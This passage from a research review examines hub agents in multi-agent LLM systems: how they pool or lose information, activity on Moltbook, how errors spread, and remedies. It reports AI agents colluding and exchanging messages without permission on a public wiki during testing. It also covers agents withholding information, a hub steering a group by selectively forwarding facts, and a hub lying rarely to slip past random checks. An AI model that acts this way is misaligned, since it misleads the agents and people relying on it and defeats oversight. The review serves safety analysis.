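Listening to everyone can also be harmful. In 44 tax problems, one agent again held all but one of the facts, and some agents held none. When the agents without facts had documents to draw on and everyone answered at once, success fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. Removing those agents' messages before the final decision brought it back to 68.9%. A hub that filters messages can therefore help a group if it can identify which agents have nothing to add. Across 11 types of problem, Park and colleagues found that the best arrangement depended on who held which facts.

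Which arrangement worked best also depended on the model that made the decision. When a Qwen3 model decided, groups did better if agents could read earlier messages than if they all answered at the same time. Answering at the same time worked best when GPT-5.5 decided. Agents that read earlier messages sometimes combined facts correctly along the way, which helped the weaker decision maker more, but they also sometimes repeated one another's mistakes. A strong hub can apparently do most of the combining itself, so it gains less from discussion among the others.

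The hubs that agents create work best when each agent can shorten its message without leaving out anything the task requires. In Silo-Bench, DeepSeek agents looking for the largest number sent nearly all their messages to one agent, without instructions to do so, and usually succeeded. An agent with 1,000 numbers needs to send only its largest. In sorting, every number matters, and Liu, Yang and colleagues report that a self-appointed leader made groups less successful on the hardest tasks because it had too much to process. The agents chose these structures themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers assign leaders to some groups and not others.

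Training can teach a coordinator to question more agents, but this does not always improve its results. Park and colleagues trained a small model to coordinate and to answer questions, rewarding it only for the quality of the final decision. On contract problems, the coordinator learned to question every agent in every case, up from 81%, and its score rose from 12% to 22%. On merger agreements, which it had not seen in training, it also questioned every agent, but its score barely changed.

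### What a summary leaves out

A hub can lose information even if every agent reports accurately. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and the delivery match, whichever type it has seen. The hub can't tell from these estimates whether they match, but it could if the agents reported the types instead.

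In 60 test cases that included such comparisons, a final reader that received the facts was right every time, while the best way of combining the agents' probabilities was right 44 times. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the lower accuracy came entirely from reporting conclusions instead of facts. When the agents held independent readings from separate sensors, their probabilities were all the hub needed. A developer could therefore let agents report conclusions when their evidence is independent, but not when its meaning depends on what another agent holds.

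Asking the right question can also greatly reduce how much agents need to communicate. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent knew an error code and another held a table of up to 64 codes and their remedies. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the pair was right in all 100 cases when the first agent sent its code before the other replied, but in only 74 when the second agent sent as much of the table as would fit. Sending the code first had no advantage once the researchers compressed the table enough to fit in one message. Questions helped in this test but hurt in the financial problems because the agent with the code knew exactly what it needed, while the coordinator in the financial problems had to guess what each agent held.

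A hub that receives every piece may still fail to use them all. Chu and Shen sent a hub a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when it could reason for longer. Compression had shortened the messages but left the hub with more reasoning to do.

Summaries in ordinary language tend to lose particular kinds of information. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that when one agent summarizes its work for the next, the facts usually survive but restrictions on their use disappear. The next agent may then disclose a confidential fact because nothing marks it as confidential. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents had to pass on rules they had worked out for themselves, and all six models tested lost some of that knowledge at the handover.

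A hub with limited space also has no simple way to decide what to keep. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) concludes that neither rare facts nor relevant ones are a safe default for a group's memory, because the decision depends on the balance of the remaining evidence between the options. In the supplier example, a hub that kept only facts that several agents knew would wrongly choose B. A hub that kept only facts that a single agent knew would choose A, but it would still choose A if B had ten well-known advantages.

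These losses may go unnoticed. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on medical and disaster-response problems, scoring both their answers and the shared record they could reconstruct afterwards. Even when all the information was reliable, dividing it among agents made the record about 34% less accurate in two settings, while the accuracy of the answers fell by only 7% and 12%. Many questions do not depend on the missing pieces. A developer who checks only the answers could therefore think a hub's summaries were complete until a later task needed information the summaries had left out.

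### When one piece is enough

A hub's job is easier when one agent's information answers the question, because the others need only pass it on. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) studied networks of 100 agents that answered questions about novels, news events and facts that had changed since the model's training. They gave 35% of the agents a passage with the answer, while other agents had incorrect or incomplete passages, or none. The agents then exchanged answers for ten rounds. No agent had to combine passages, so the experiment tests how a correct answer spreads more than how agents pool complementary information.

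Networks in which most agents have few links and a small number have very many (a power-law distribution) spread correct answers better than networks with purely random links. More agents reached the right answer when the best-connected ones held the correct passages. Giving those passages to poorly connected agents made little difference.

When Jain and colleagues mixed models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, more agents reached the truth if the larger models had the most links. Liu and colleagues, in their work on how widely agents read, also found a benefit from placing stronger agents at the centre. In their task, neighbouring agents had to choose different colours, and the benefit grew with the size of the group, from 1.5 fewer conflicts in groups of eight to 10.6 fewer in groups of fifty.

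Agents also did better when they could explain themselves. On the questions about novels, 54% of agents finished with the right answer when they could exchange only answers, compared with 70% when they could write up to 100 tokens. All these agents ran on small models that are now old.

Power-law networks had an advantage, but their results also varied more than those of chains or trees when Jain and colleagues assigned the passages at random. So many agents listened to the same few that much depended on which passages those few received.

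## What is observed where AI agents meet in the open

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the task, the models and the links. On open platforms, no experimenter sets these for everyone, so any hubs form without a researcher's help. The largest such platform is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

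*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record, covering about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents between 27 January and 6 October. Most of the activity came early. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

Attention on Moltbook is very unequal, so hubs certainly exist. It is much less clear whether they influence anyone.

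### Who gets the attention

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) covers Moltbook's first 12 days, *MoltGraph* (2026) covers a 30-day window with 57,465 posts, and *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compares five topics with their counterparts on Reddit. In the table, a Gini coefficient closer to one means greater inequality.

| Study | Agents | What it counts | Inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 15,083 | Upvotes received | Gini 0.992 |
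| *Let There Be Claws* | 15,083 | Posts written | Gini 0.601 |
| *Social Simulacra in the Wild* | 5,042 | Posts and comments written | Gini 0.84 (Reddit: 0.47) |
| *MoltGraph* | 11,874 | Overall engagement | Top 1% account for 29% |

A Gini coefficient of 0.992 would result if about 120 of the 15,083 accounts shared all the upvotes equally and the rest got none. But upvotes are a poor measure of attention on Moltbook. According to *Form Without Function*, 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it has about ten times as many.

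Comments are better evidence that one agent's post entered another agent's context, although agents can also read without replying. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Spam can badly distort such figures. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 0.8% of posts from their analysis because bots had flooded them with about 10 million comments, roughly half of all the comments in their data.

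*Let There Be Claws* found that the agents that attracted the most comments were mostly not the ones that wrote the most, and that only about 1% of links ran in both directions. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), with data up to 31 July, also found mainly one-way exchanges on Moltbook and much more back-and-forth on Reddit. A prominent agent on Moltbook is therefore more like a broadcaster than like Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders, who talked with the people around them.

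In *MoltGraph*, the top 1% of agents had only 10% to 12% of the links but 46% of the "betweenness", a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other agents run through a given agent. This is consistent with the claim about relaying but does not establish it, because a path does not show that any information travelled along it. If agent B comments on C's post about encryption, and A comments on B's post about recipes, then B lies on a path from C to A but may have told A nothing about encryption. Threads also leave little room for relaying. In discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest chain of replies was typically three comments long, however large the discussion.

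None of these studies traces where the information in a post came from, so they do not test whether a few agents gather what the rest use.

### Whether the same agents stay prominent

Links were unequally distributed in all eight weeks covered by *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026), but this would also be true if different agents had the most links each week.

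Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ranked agents for each day by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from agents that themselves receive a lot of it. They called the agents above the largest gap in each ranking supernodes. There were never more than nine, and they changed from day to day. The turnover is more informative than the small number, which means little because the largest gap in a ranking is usually near the top. When the researchers asked on the platform which users were influential, the agents did not agree on any names and often relied on invented references.

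The paper appeared on 19 February, so it covers only about three weeks, and more durable leaders may have emerged later. But an agent would have to keep producing popular posts to remain a hub, because comments on each post drop off quickly. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post receives comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, and that this pattern held from February to August.

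### Whether they change what others write

Li and colleagues ran two tests of influence. In the first, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten were closer in meaning to the three most popular of those posts or the three least popular. In the second, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, to see whether the later ones were closer in meaning to that post. They made the same comparison with random posts from the same day, because two agents may write about the same news without either influencing the other. They found no shift beyond chance in either test.

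These tests could miss some kinds of influence. Only an agent with at least 40 posts has both full windows in the second test, and the paper reports that the busiest agents change least. A single fact or link that an agent picked up would also barely change an average over 20 posts. Most importantly, the researchers pooled comments on everyone's posts, so they did not compare hubs with ordinary agents. The results make it unlikely that commenting on a post changes what agents habitually write about, but a hub could still spread a particular claim.

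Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from a month of data on 148,000 agents. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on the norms of their communities. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) followed 179,062 agents for 100 days and concluded that communities differ in language because each attracts agents that already write the way its members do, which may also explain the convergence reported in *MoltNet*.

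Timing could also explain part of the conflict. According to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), agents on Moltbook respond to what is in their context but have no lasting social memory. Such an agent could echo a hub's post in a comment and then write its own next post as if it had never read it. The disagreement about whether votes affect later posts remains unresolved.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation could reach the whole population through Moltbook's hubs and persist indefinitely. They base this on a result about epidemics in idealized networks, where each contact with an infected individual can pass on the infection. But they did not measure how often agents adopt a claim they read. Comments per post also fit the extreme inequality of a power law less well over the full eight months than at launch. The warning is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has yet observed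 such a spread on Moltbook.

### People, owners and rankings

Even if one account clearly influenced another, the influence might have come from a person. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also reports that people got around the platform's checks and ran spam campaigns through agent accounts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human involvement from the timing of an agent's posts. The software that most of the agents use activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person has stepped in. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with three gaps of four hours scores zero, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores about 1.06. Li concluded that people were overwhelmingly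 responsible for the stories that made Moltbook famous, in which agents founded religions and declared hostility towards humanity.

An agent that posts regularly may still be following a detailed script written by its owner. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public records alone cannot show how far the agents make their own decisions.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of participants. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 each on average. If one owner's agents all comment on the same account, that account looks like a hub even if nobody else has noticed it. Counting accounts separately can also miss an influential owner, since 88 modest accounts could together reach more agents than any single hub does.

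Moltbook's design determines much of what agents see. Its feed can rank posts by votes, and every new agent joins the same five communities, or "submolts". *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) also describes a leaderboard based on "karma", a reputation score. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), ten submolts hold 85.1% of all posts. *Let There Be Claws* points to a feedback loop in which early votes make a post more visible, which brings it more votes. Some of Moltbook's hubs may therefore owe their position to the ranking, as the prominent agents in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment partly did.

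On Chirper.ai, an older platform, a person writes a short description of an agent and the platform then runs it, so people do little day-to-day steering. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) collected more than 140 million posts by about 70,000 of these agents between May 2023 and April 2024, and found that a few agents had far more links than the rest. So hubs can form without daily human steering. But the platform may also have helped create them, because its agents can request a list of trending posts (*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, 2026).

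### Agreement without influence

Agents running on the same model often make the same choices without having read one another. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) measured this effect in groups of 100 agents choosing among 114 scientific papers. When agents chose independently, the Gini coefficient for how often they picked each paper was already about 0.75. When they could see others' choices, it rose to about 0.84, and the number of papers that at least one agent picked fell from about 75 to 53. Influence increased the concentration, but someone who saw only the groups with visible choices might attribute all of the concentration to influence.

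This problem affects attempts to trace cascades on Moltbook. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) proposes counting a cascade whenever at least two agents use the same phrase of two to five words, and treating the earliest post as its source. Two agents running on the same model that independently wrote "persistent memory" would count as a cascade. Even Bakshy and colleagues' stricter method for Twitter could not rule out shared interests as an explanation.

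### A wiki where agents copied what they saw

A small German wiki provides better evidence that AI agents in the open affect what others write. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used it to pass one another notes about a timed test, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the public record of 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames, concentrating on the 1,201 that wrote about the test. The record includes each page's text and the list of recent edits as they stood before an agent wrote.

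Agents that added to an existing page chose it roughly in proportion to its share of the last 100 edits. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a single recent edit. Among equally visible pages, those with a few past writers were 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as those with almost none, but those with fifty were no more likely to be chosen than those with a few. In the laboratory, by contrast, agents that could see how many links each candidate had tended to choose the best-connected one.

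Agents copied wording too. When most earlier uses on the page and most recent uses elsewhere favoured different forms, agents using an expression for the first time followed the page 72% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues describe the probability of writing form A instead of form B as

μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)·ρ,

where ρ is the share of form A among the uses the agent can see, and μ_A and μ_B are the chances that it writes A or B out of habit. The two habits add up to about 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for matters such as capital letters. If they are equally strong, an agent that sees only form A will write it about 96% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second. A newly coined term can therefore last a long time just because someone used it first.

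A few agents could set conventions for many others because they were early, not because they were well connected. Agents were typically active for about two hours and made an average of five edits, which left little time to become a hub, but their words remained on the page for agents that arrived later. The cause is somewhat uncertain because the researchers know what was visible but not what each agent read. Agents on the same page also often had the same task, which could make their wording more similar.

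The hubs on this wiki were pages. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, found that one page, almost certainly the front page, had 2,327 edits under 342 names. A monitor that looked only for well-connected agents would have missed this hub. Murtuza also classed 31.6% of all edits as messages to other agents.

The same paper shows how easily an analyst can find coordination by mistake. Murtuza tested whether edits made to a page within 24 hours of each other came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The first analysis found that they did, with a p-value of about 0.0005, but it had excluded every pair of edits by the same agent. The corrected analysis found that they came from different agents less often than chance would predict, because agents often made several edits in a row. This doesn't contradict the evidence of messages between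 agents, but it means that closely timed edits are a poor way to detect such messages.

Copies of one model could also have found the same page without following anyone, if they all thought of the same page name. *More than Independent* (2026) separated the two explanations in a game played by up to 16 copies with a shared wiki. The rate at which two copies independently made the same choice predicted the rate at which larger groups colluded, and seeing what others had already written made collusion more frequent still.

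### Inside companies and laboratories

Many deployed systems have a coordinator that is a hub by design. Researchers could use these systems' message logs to measure how often workers follow a mistaken instruction, or how often a coordinator's summary omits something the workers need. Companies publish very little of this data, and the detailed records that exist come mainly from incidents. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters revealed it. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September, but much of it was unconfirmed, and they usually could not tell whose agents were involved.

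METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) measured one coordinator's reach among about 1,200 OpenAI test agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission. The coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. With a sample of 30, the true share of agents it reached could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Nobody had appointed this agent as coordinator, so the reach of coordinators that developers build into ordinary systems may differ.

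## When it is dangerous for a few agents to hold the information

An agent that many others rely on can do a lot of damage when it fails, and so can an obscure agent that holds the only copy of something the group needs. Which is more dangerous depends on how much the agents' information overlaps and whether anyone can tell when some of it is missing or wrong.

### One source, three sources or eight pieces

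The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose each agent fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, and that a failure means its information is missing or wrong.

| What the task needs | Chance that the group fails |
| --- | --- |
| One source | 5% |
| A majority of three agents with the same information | 0.7% |
| Eight separate pieces, each with a different agent | 34% |
| Eight separate pieces, and a ninth agent to relay them | 37% |

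The majority fails only if at least two of the three agents fail, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³. The task with eight pieces fails unless every holder succeeds, so its probability of failure is 1 − 0.95⁸. Including the relay raises the exponent to nine.

Complementary information can spread production across many agents, as Alaa and colleagues argued, but it also makes every agent that holds some of it a point of failure. In the last row, the relay adds only three percentage points to a risk that was already 34%, so a developer who protected only the hub would leave nearly all of the risk in place.

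The hub that relays the pieces matters more when each piece is useful on its own. If each of the eight pieces is worth an eighth of the total and each holder fails 5% of the time, the group loses 5% of the value on average. Adding a hub that fails equally often nearly doubles the loss, to 9.75%. It also makes losing everything far more likely, because the hub can lose all eight pieces by itself, while without it all eight holders would have to fail at once.

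These figures assume that agents fail independently, and copies of one model do not. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions with one right and one wrong answer. They express the value of N agents as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. With ρ at about 0.7, ten agents are worth 1.4 independent ones. Forty are worth hardly more, since the formula approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. Agents running on different developers' models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them worth 2.2.

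Suppose that a shared cause makes all three agents right or wrong together in a fraction ρ of cases, and that they fail independently in the rest. The majority then fails 3.6% of the time at ρ = 0.68, the average for agents on the same model, and 2.4% of the time at ρ = 0.40. Redundancy still helps, but much less than in the table, where the majority fails 0.7% of the time. These correlations may be unusually high because they were measured on questions about common misconceptions.

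Shared failures have the opposite effect on the task with eight pieces. One failure is enough to spoil an attempt, so the same number of failures spoils fewer attempts when they come together. On the same assumption, the risk at ρ = 0.68 falls from 34% to 14%. However, agents that work on different pieces probably share fewer failures than agents that answer the same question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, which weakens the common practice of using one model to judge another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate the problem because some of the correlation comes from luck. If three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors match perfectly,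 but none of them has made a mistake. Still, a model from another company is probably a better check on a model than a second copy of it, though not a fully independent one.

### Where an error starts

Researchers have studied faulty and malicious agents in networks of different shapes since at least 2024. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) draws on that work to argue that a network's structure affects how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain.

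In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks where a manager directs workers, every agent came to rely on the notice if it started with the manager. If it started with a worker, 9.7% of agents relied on it in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

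The manager tended to stop the workers' errors from spreading but passed on its own. Suppose a manager and nine workers are equally likely to introduce an error, and the LangGraph rates apply. Out of ten errors, the one from the manager would reach all ten agents, while the nine from workers would reach about nine agents in total, so the manager would cause about half of the spread with a tenth of the errors. However, Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agent's standing instructions, so the experiment is closer to a manager with bad instructions than to one that makes a single mistake and could still correct it.

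The error also spread among agents that had no manager. Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks, including chains and groups in which agents broadcast to one another. In five of the six, including some that had reviewers, the error eventually reached every agent.

Their model of the process helps to explain this. In each round, an agent that has accepted the false claim passes it to a given reader with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. A single error grows at first if

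β·λ > δ,

where λ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly its links feed back on one another. With two-way links, λ is 2 for ten agents in a ring, 3 for ten in a star, and 9 if everyone reads everyone. In the version of the model that fitted best, δ was never above 0.025 and β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, so the error would have grown in any of these networks. Shape would matter more if agents often corrected themselves. If half of those that had accepted the claim dropped it each round, it would grow only with a β above 0.25 in the ring, 0.17 in the star and 0.06 in the fully linked group.

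The condition does not show how far an error can spread in a one-way pipeline, where λ is zero because nothing flows back. An error cannot multiply there, but it can still pass from each agent to the next. In one chain that Xie and colleagues tested, an error reached 92% of the agents.

*ResMAS* (2026) found that groups coped better with random agent failures when they had more members and more links. Extra links let information get around a failed agent, but they also create more routes for a convincing falsehood to spread.

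### How errors grow under different designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared whole designs across 260 combinations of model, task and design. In the independent design, agents work alone and a final step joins their answers. In the centralized design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. In the decentralized design, agents debate one another. The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

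| Design | Error growth, estimated from logs | Tasks failed | Extra turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | None |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 58% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 52.3% | 263% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 515% |
| Central | 4.4 | 53.7% | 285% |

The error-growth figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so a figure of 17 does not mean that a group of independent agents fails 17 times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if n agents handle separate subtasks and any surviving error spoils the result, the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The groups in the table had at most four agents, so under those conditions their limit would be four times.

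The independent design's failure rate was about ten points higher than a single agent's, while the other designs were all within two points of the single agent. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences between the designs, error growth by itself had no significant effect on success.

The comparison is also not a fair test of redundancy, because the independent design had no step that compared the answers or took a vote. It supports the narrower conclusion that some agent should check the pieces before they go into the answer. Peers did this about as well as a hub. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

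### Missing, distorted and withheld information

A missing piece does less harm if somebody notices. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages in 15,882 runs of web, office and programming tasks. In every design, a worker gathered evidence for a final decision. One design passed the evidence through a verifier, another sent it to a supervisor, and a third kept the verifier but added a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker. Groups with the direct route succeeded in 53.0% of runs, and the others in about 3%.

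Part of the gap comes from the set-up, since most of the faults struck the last handover, where the other designs had no second route. The second route made almost no difference when the fault came before the two routes split. Success depended on whether the group could still get the information from somewhere. In one test on website administration, 74 of 82 runs succeeded when the agents obtained the data again later, while all 28 runs without a later copy failed.

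Distorted evidence is harder to notice than lost evidence. Every failure with complete records gave an immediate warning sign when all the evidence disappeared at the last handover, but 76.2% of failures gave none when part of the evidence was missing and the message still looked valid. The second route prevented many visible failures but few silent ones, so silent failures made up over half of those that remained. Some of them would have done no immediate harm, because Zhou and colleagues could count a run as failed for lack of supporting evidence even if the answer was right.

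Small distortions also add up. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. Its accuracy on questions about their content fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite. A current model would probably lose less each time, but even a 1% loss per rewrite would remove nearly 8% of the content after eight.

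An agent may also withhold information on purpose. Hammond and colleagues describe information as a strategic asset, using the example of a used car. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it and may refuse a sound car. They expect that as AI agents become more capable, such motives will limit exchange between them more than technical constraints do. Their argument comes from economics, not from an experiment on language models. Galeotti and Goyal's model excludes the problem by assuming that agents are honest.

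Strongly complementary information makes withholding more profitable. Suppose a task is worth 80 points and needs all eight pieces of information. Each holder can block the whole 80, so each could demand a large share, and the demands could easily add up to more than 80. If every piece were worth 10 points regardless of the others, a holder could withhold only 10. If two agents held the same piece, neither could block the task by withholding it alone.

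### Steering the whole group

A hub can steer a group without stating anything false. In the earlier choice between two suppliers, A has three advantages and B has two. A hub that forwards both of B's advantages but only one of A's will lead the group to choose B. To detect this, someone would have to compare what the hub sent with what it had received, because checking each statement separately would find no errors.

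Steering does not require a hub, however. Cheating spread without one in Vaid's networks, and Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which one manipulated input spread through as many as a million agents. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group a thousand times larger would need just a few more.

### What makes a hub dangerous

A hub is most worrying when nobody else can check it, as in the most efficient equilibrium of Galeotti and Goyal's model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar lack of checking among agents from different organizations. Agents accept each other's output as valid and often lose track of the overall objective, so errors pass through the system unnoticed.

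A second agent that gets all its evidence through the hub is a weak check on it. It can catch contradictions in what the hub sends, but not omissions. A hub is therefore a greater risk when other agents have no other source for the information than when they use it only for convenience.

A check can fail even when agents have the evidence to carry it out, if they defer to others. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus with almost no correction, while small ones stayed more independent. If this holds generally, better models could make a mistaken hub more dangerous. But capable models do not always go along with others. In Vaid's experiments, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test.

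Several hubs offer little more protection than one if they all run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that such agents can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about layered safeguards, which depend on their parts failing under different conditions. Hammond and colleagues treat the underlying models themselves as critical points in the network. If a few models power most agents, a flaw in one model can affect agents that have never exchanged a message, and a map of the agents' links would not show the connection.

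A hub that gains by misleading others can also choose when to do so. Suppose someone checks one message in ten at random. A hub that lies in 20 messages has a 12% chance of escaping notice, but one that lies only once, about a valuable decision, has a 90% chance. A good record is therefore weak evidence about how such a hub will behave when the stakes are high.

An agent can also become a hub without anyone's approval. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems may take on a more central role than anyone intended, and weaker models sometimes became central in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*. The lack of an independent check deserves the most attention of all these conditions, because the others do much of their damage by making checks fail.

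### Why a hub may still be worth having

A hub gives a developer one place to check the work, keep a log and send out corrections. In the example with eight pieces, a hub that adds its own 5% risk still lowers the group's failure rate if it catches and repairs more than about one in eight of the holders' errors. If it catches half of them, the group fails 22% of the time, compared with 34% without a hub.

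Kim and colleagues' logs suggest that hubs do catch errors. The rate at which agents overlooked something the group had already established was 8.3% in the central design and 24.1% in the independent one. Contradictions were also less common in the central design, at 9.1% compared with 16.8%. Debate among peers brought a smaller improvement, with rates of 11.2% for oversights and 11.5% for contradictions.

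Whether this is worth the extra turns depends on the task. Central coordination raised scores on financial analysis by 80.8% relative to a single agent, because different agents could examine filings, news and operations at the same time. It halved scores on a planning task whose steps depended on one another.

A hub's checks can also go wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared failures across network shapes and found that pipelines were especially prone to losing facts along the way. Central designs had more trouble with verification, as the hub's standard gradually drifted away from what its workers were doing. A log makes this drift easier to find if someone reads it.

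Errors also become harder to correct over time. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, compared with nearly four for a correction at the sixth. By then, other agents had built on the error, so fixing the original statement was no longer enough. A hub that reads everything is well placed to intervene early.

### Remedies and what they cost

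A developer can give each piece of information to more than one agent. With two holders for each of the eight pieces, the chance of losing any piece falls from 34% to 2%, but this requires eight more agents. A second holder helps when a piece is missing, but if the two holders disagree, the group can tell that something is wrong but not which of them to believe. Using three holders and a majority vote for each piece would reduce the risk of error to 5.7%, with 24 agents instead of eight. Each additional holder could also leak confidential information.

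These gains shrink if the agents holding the information run on the same model. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, which reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Mixing two models lowered the correlation to 0.40, but it requires a developer to run a second model.

The holders should also get their information separately. Zhou and colleagues found that forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence only repeated the error, whereas checking the source again could correct it. In a pipeline, all 18 test runs recovered when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none did when it also affected the replacement.

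Zhou and colleagues saved two requests per normal run, about 15% of the pipeline's total, by going back to the source only when the evidence failed a check instead of every time. This depends on a check that can detect incomplete evidence, which is easier when the evidence is a form with required fields than when it is a summary in ordinary prose.

Direct links let agents bypass a hub, but they can also add back the reading that the hub was meant to save. In the earlier example of 100 agents, the hub's digest cut reading to 99,000 tokens per round. If one other agent also read the 99 original messages, it could tell what the hub had left out, but the total would rise by 49,500 tokens, or half.

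Source labels show readers how much support a claim has. Without them, if ten agents repeat a claim they all learned from one hub, it appears to have ten supporters when it has only one source.

Xie and colleagues built a filter that uses this idea. It splits messages into separate claims, records where each came from and blocks those that contradict confirmed claims. In its middle setting, it thoroughly checks uncertain claims only if they come from hubs, where an error would reach the most agents. In at least 89% of runs, the filter prevented the planted error from taking hold. Thorough checks take more work because they involve looking for outside evidence. Every agent also comes to rely on the record of confirmed claims, so if a false claim enters it early, the filter could block true claims that contradict it.

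Instructing agents to challenge one another takes fewer resources. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) reports that prompting agents to dispute suspicious messages can recover performance lost to faulty agents. But on HiddenBench, assigning a dissenter improved one model's performance and worsened another's.

Limits on access address a different danger, in which harmful behaviour spreads because agents can see it. Sepehr Ilami and Babak Heydari examined this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played six games of 20 rounds each. Each agent saw an anonymous summary of the previous round and the past actions of any agents the researchers let it observe.

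In one game, agents could keep their points or contribute them to a common pool. Groups did best when nobody could observe anyone else, because agents who could observe others mostly copied their low contributions. In games where the group gained by coordinating or by sharing discoveries, more observation tended to help or made little difference.

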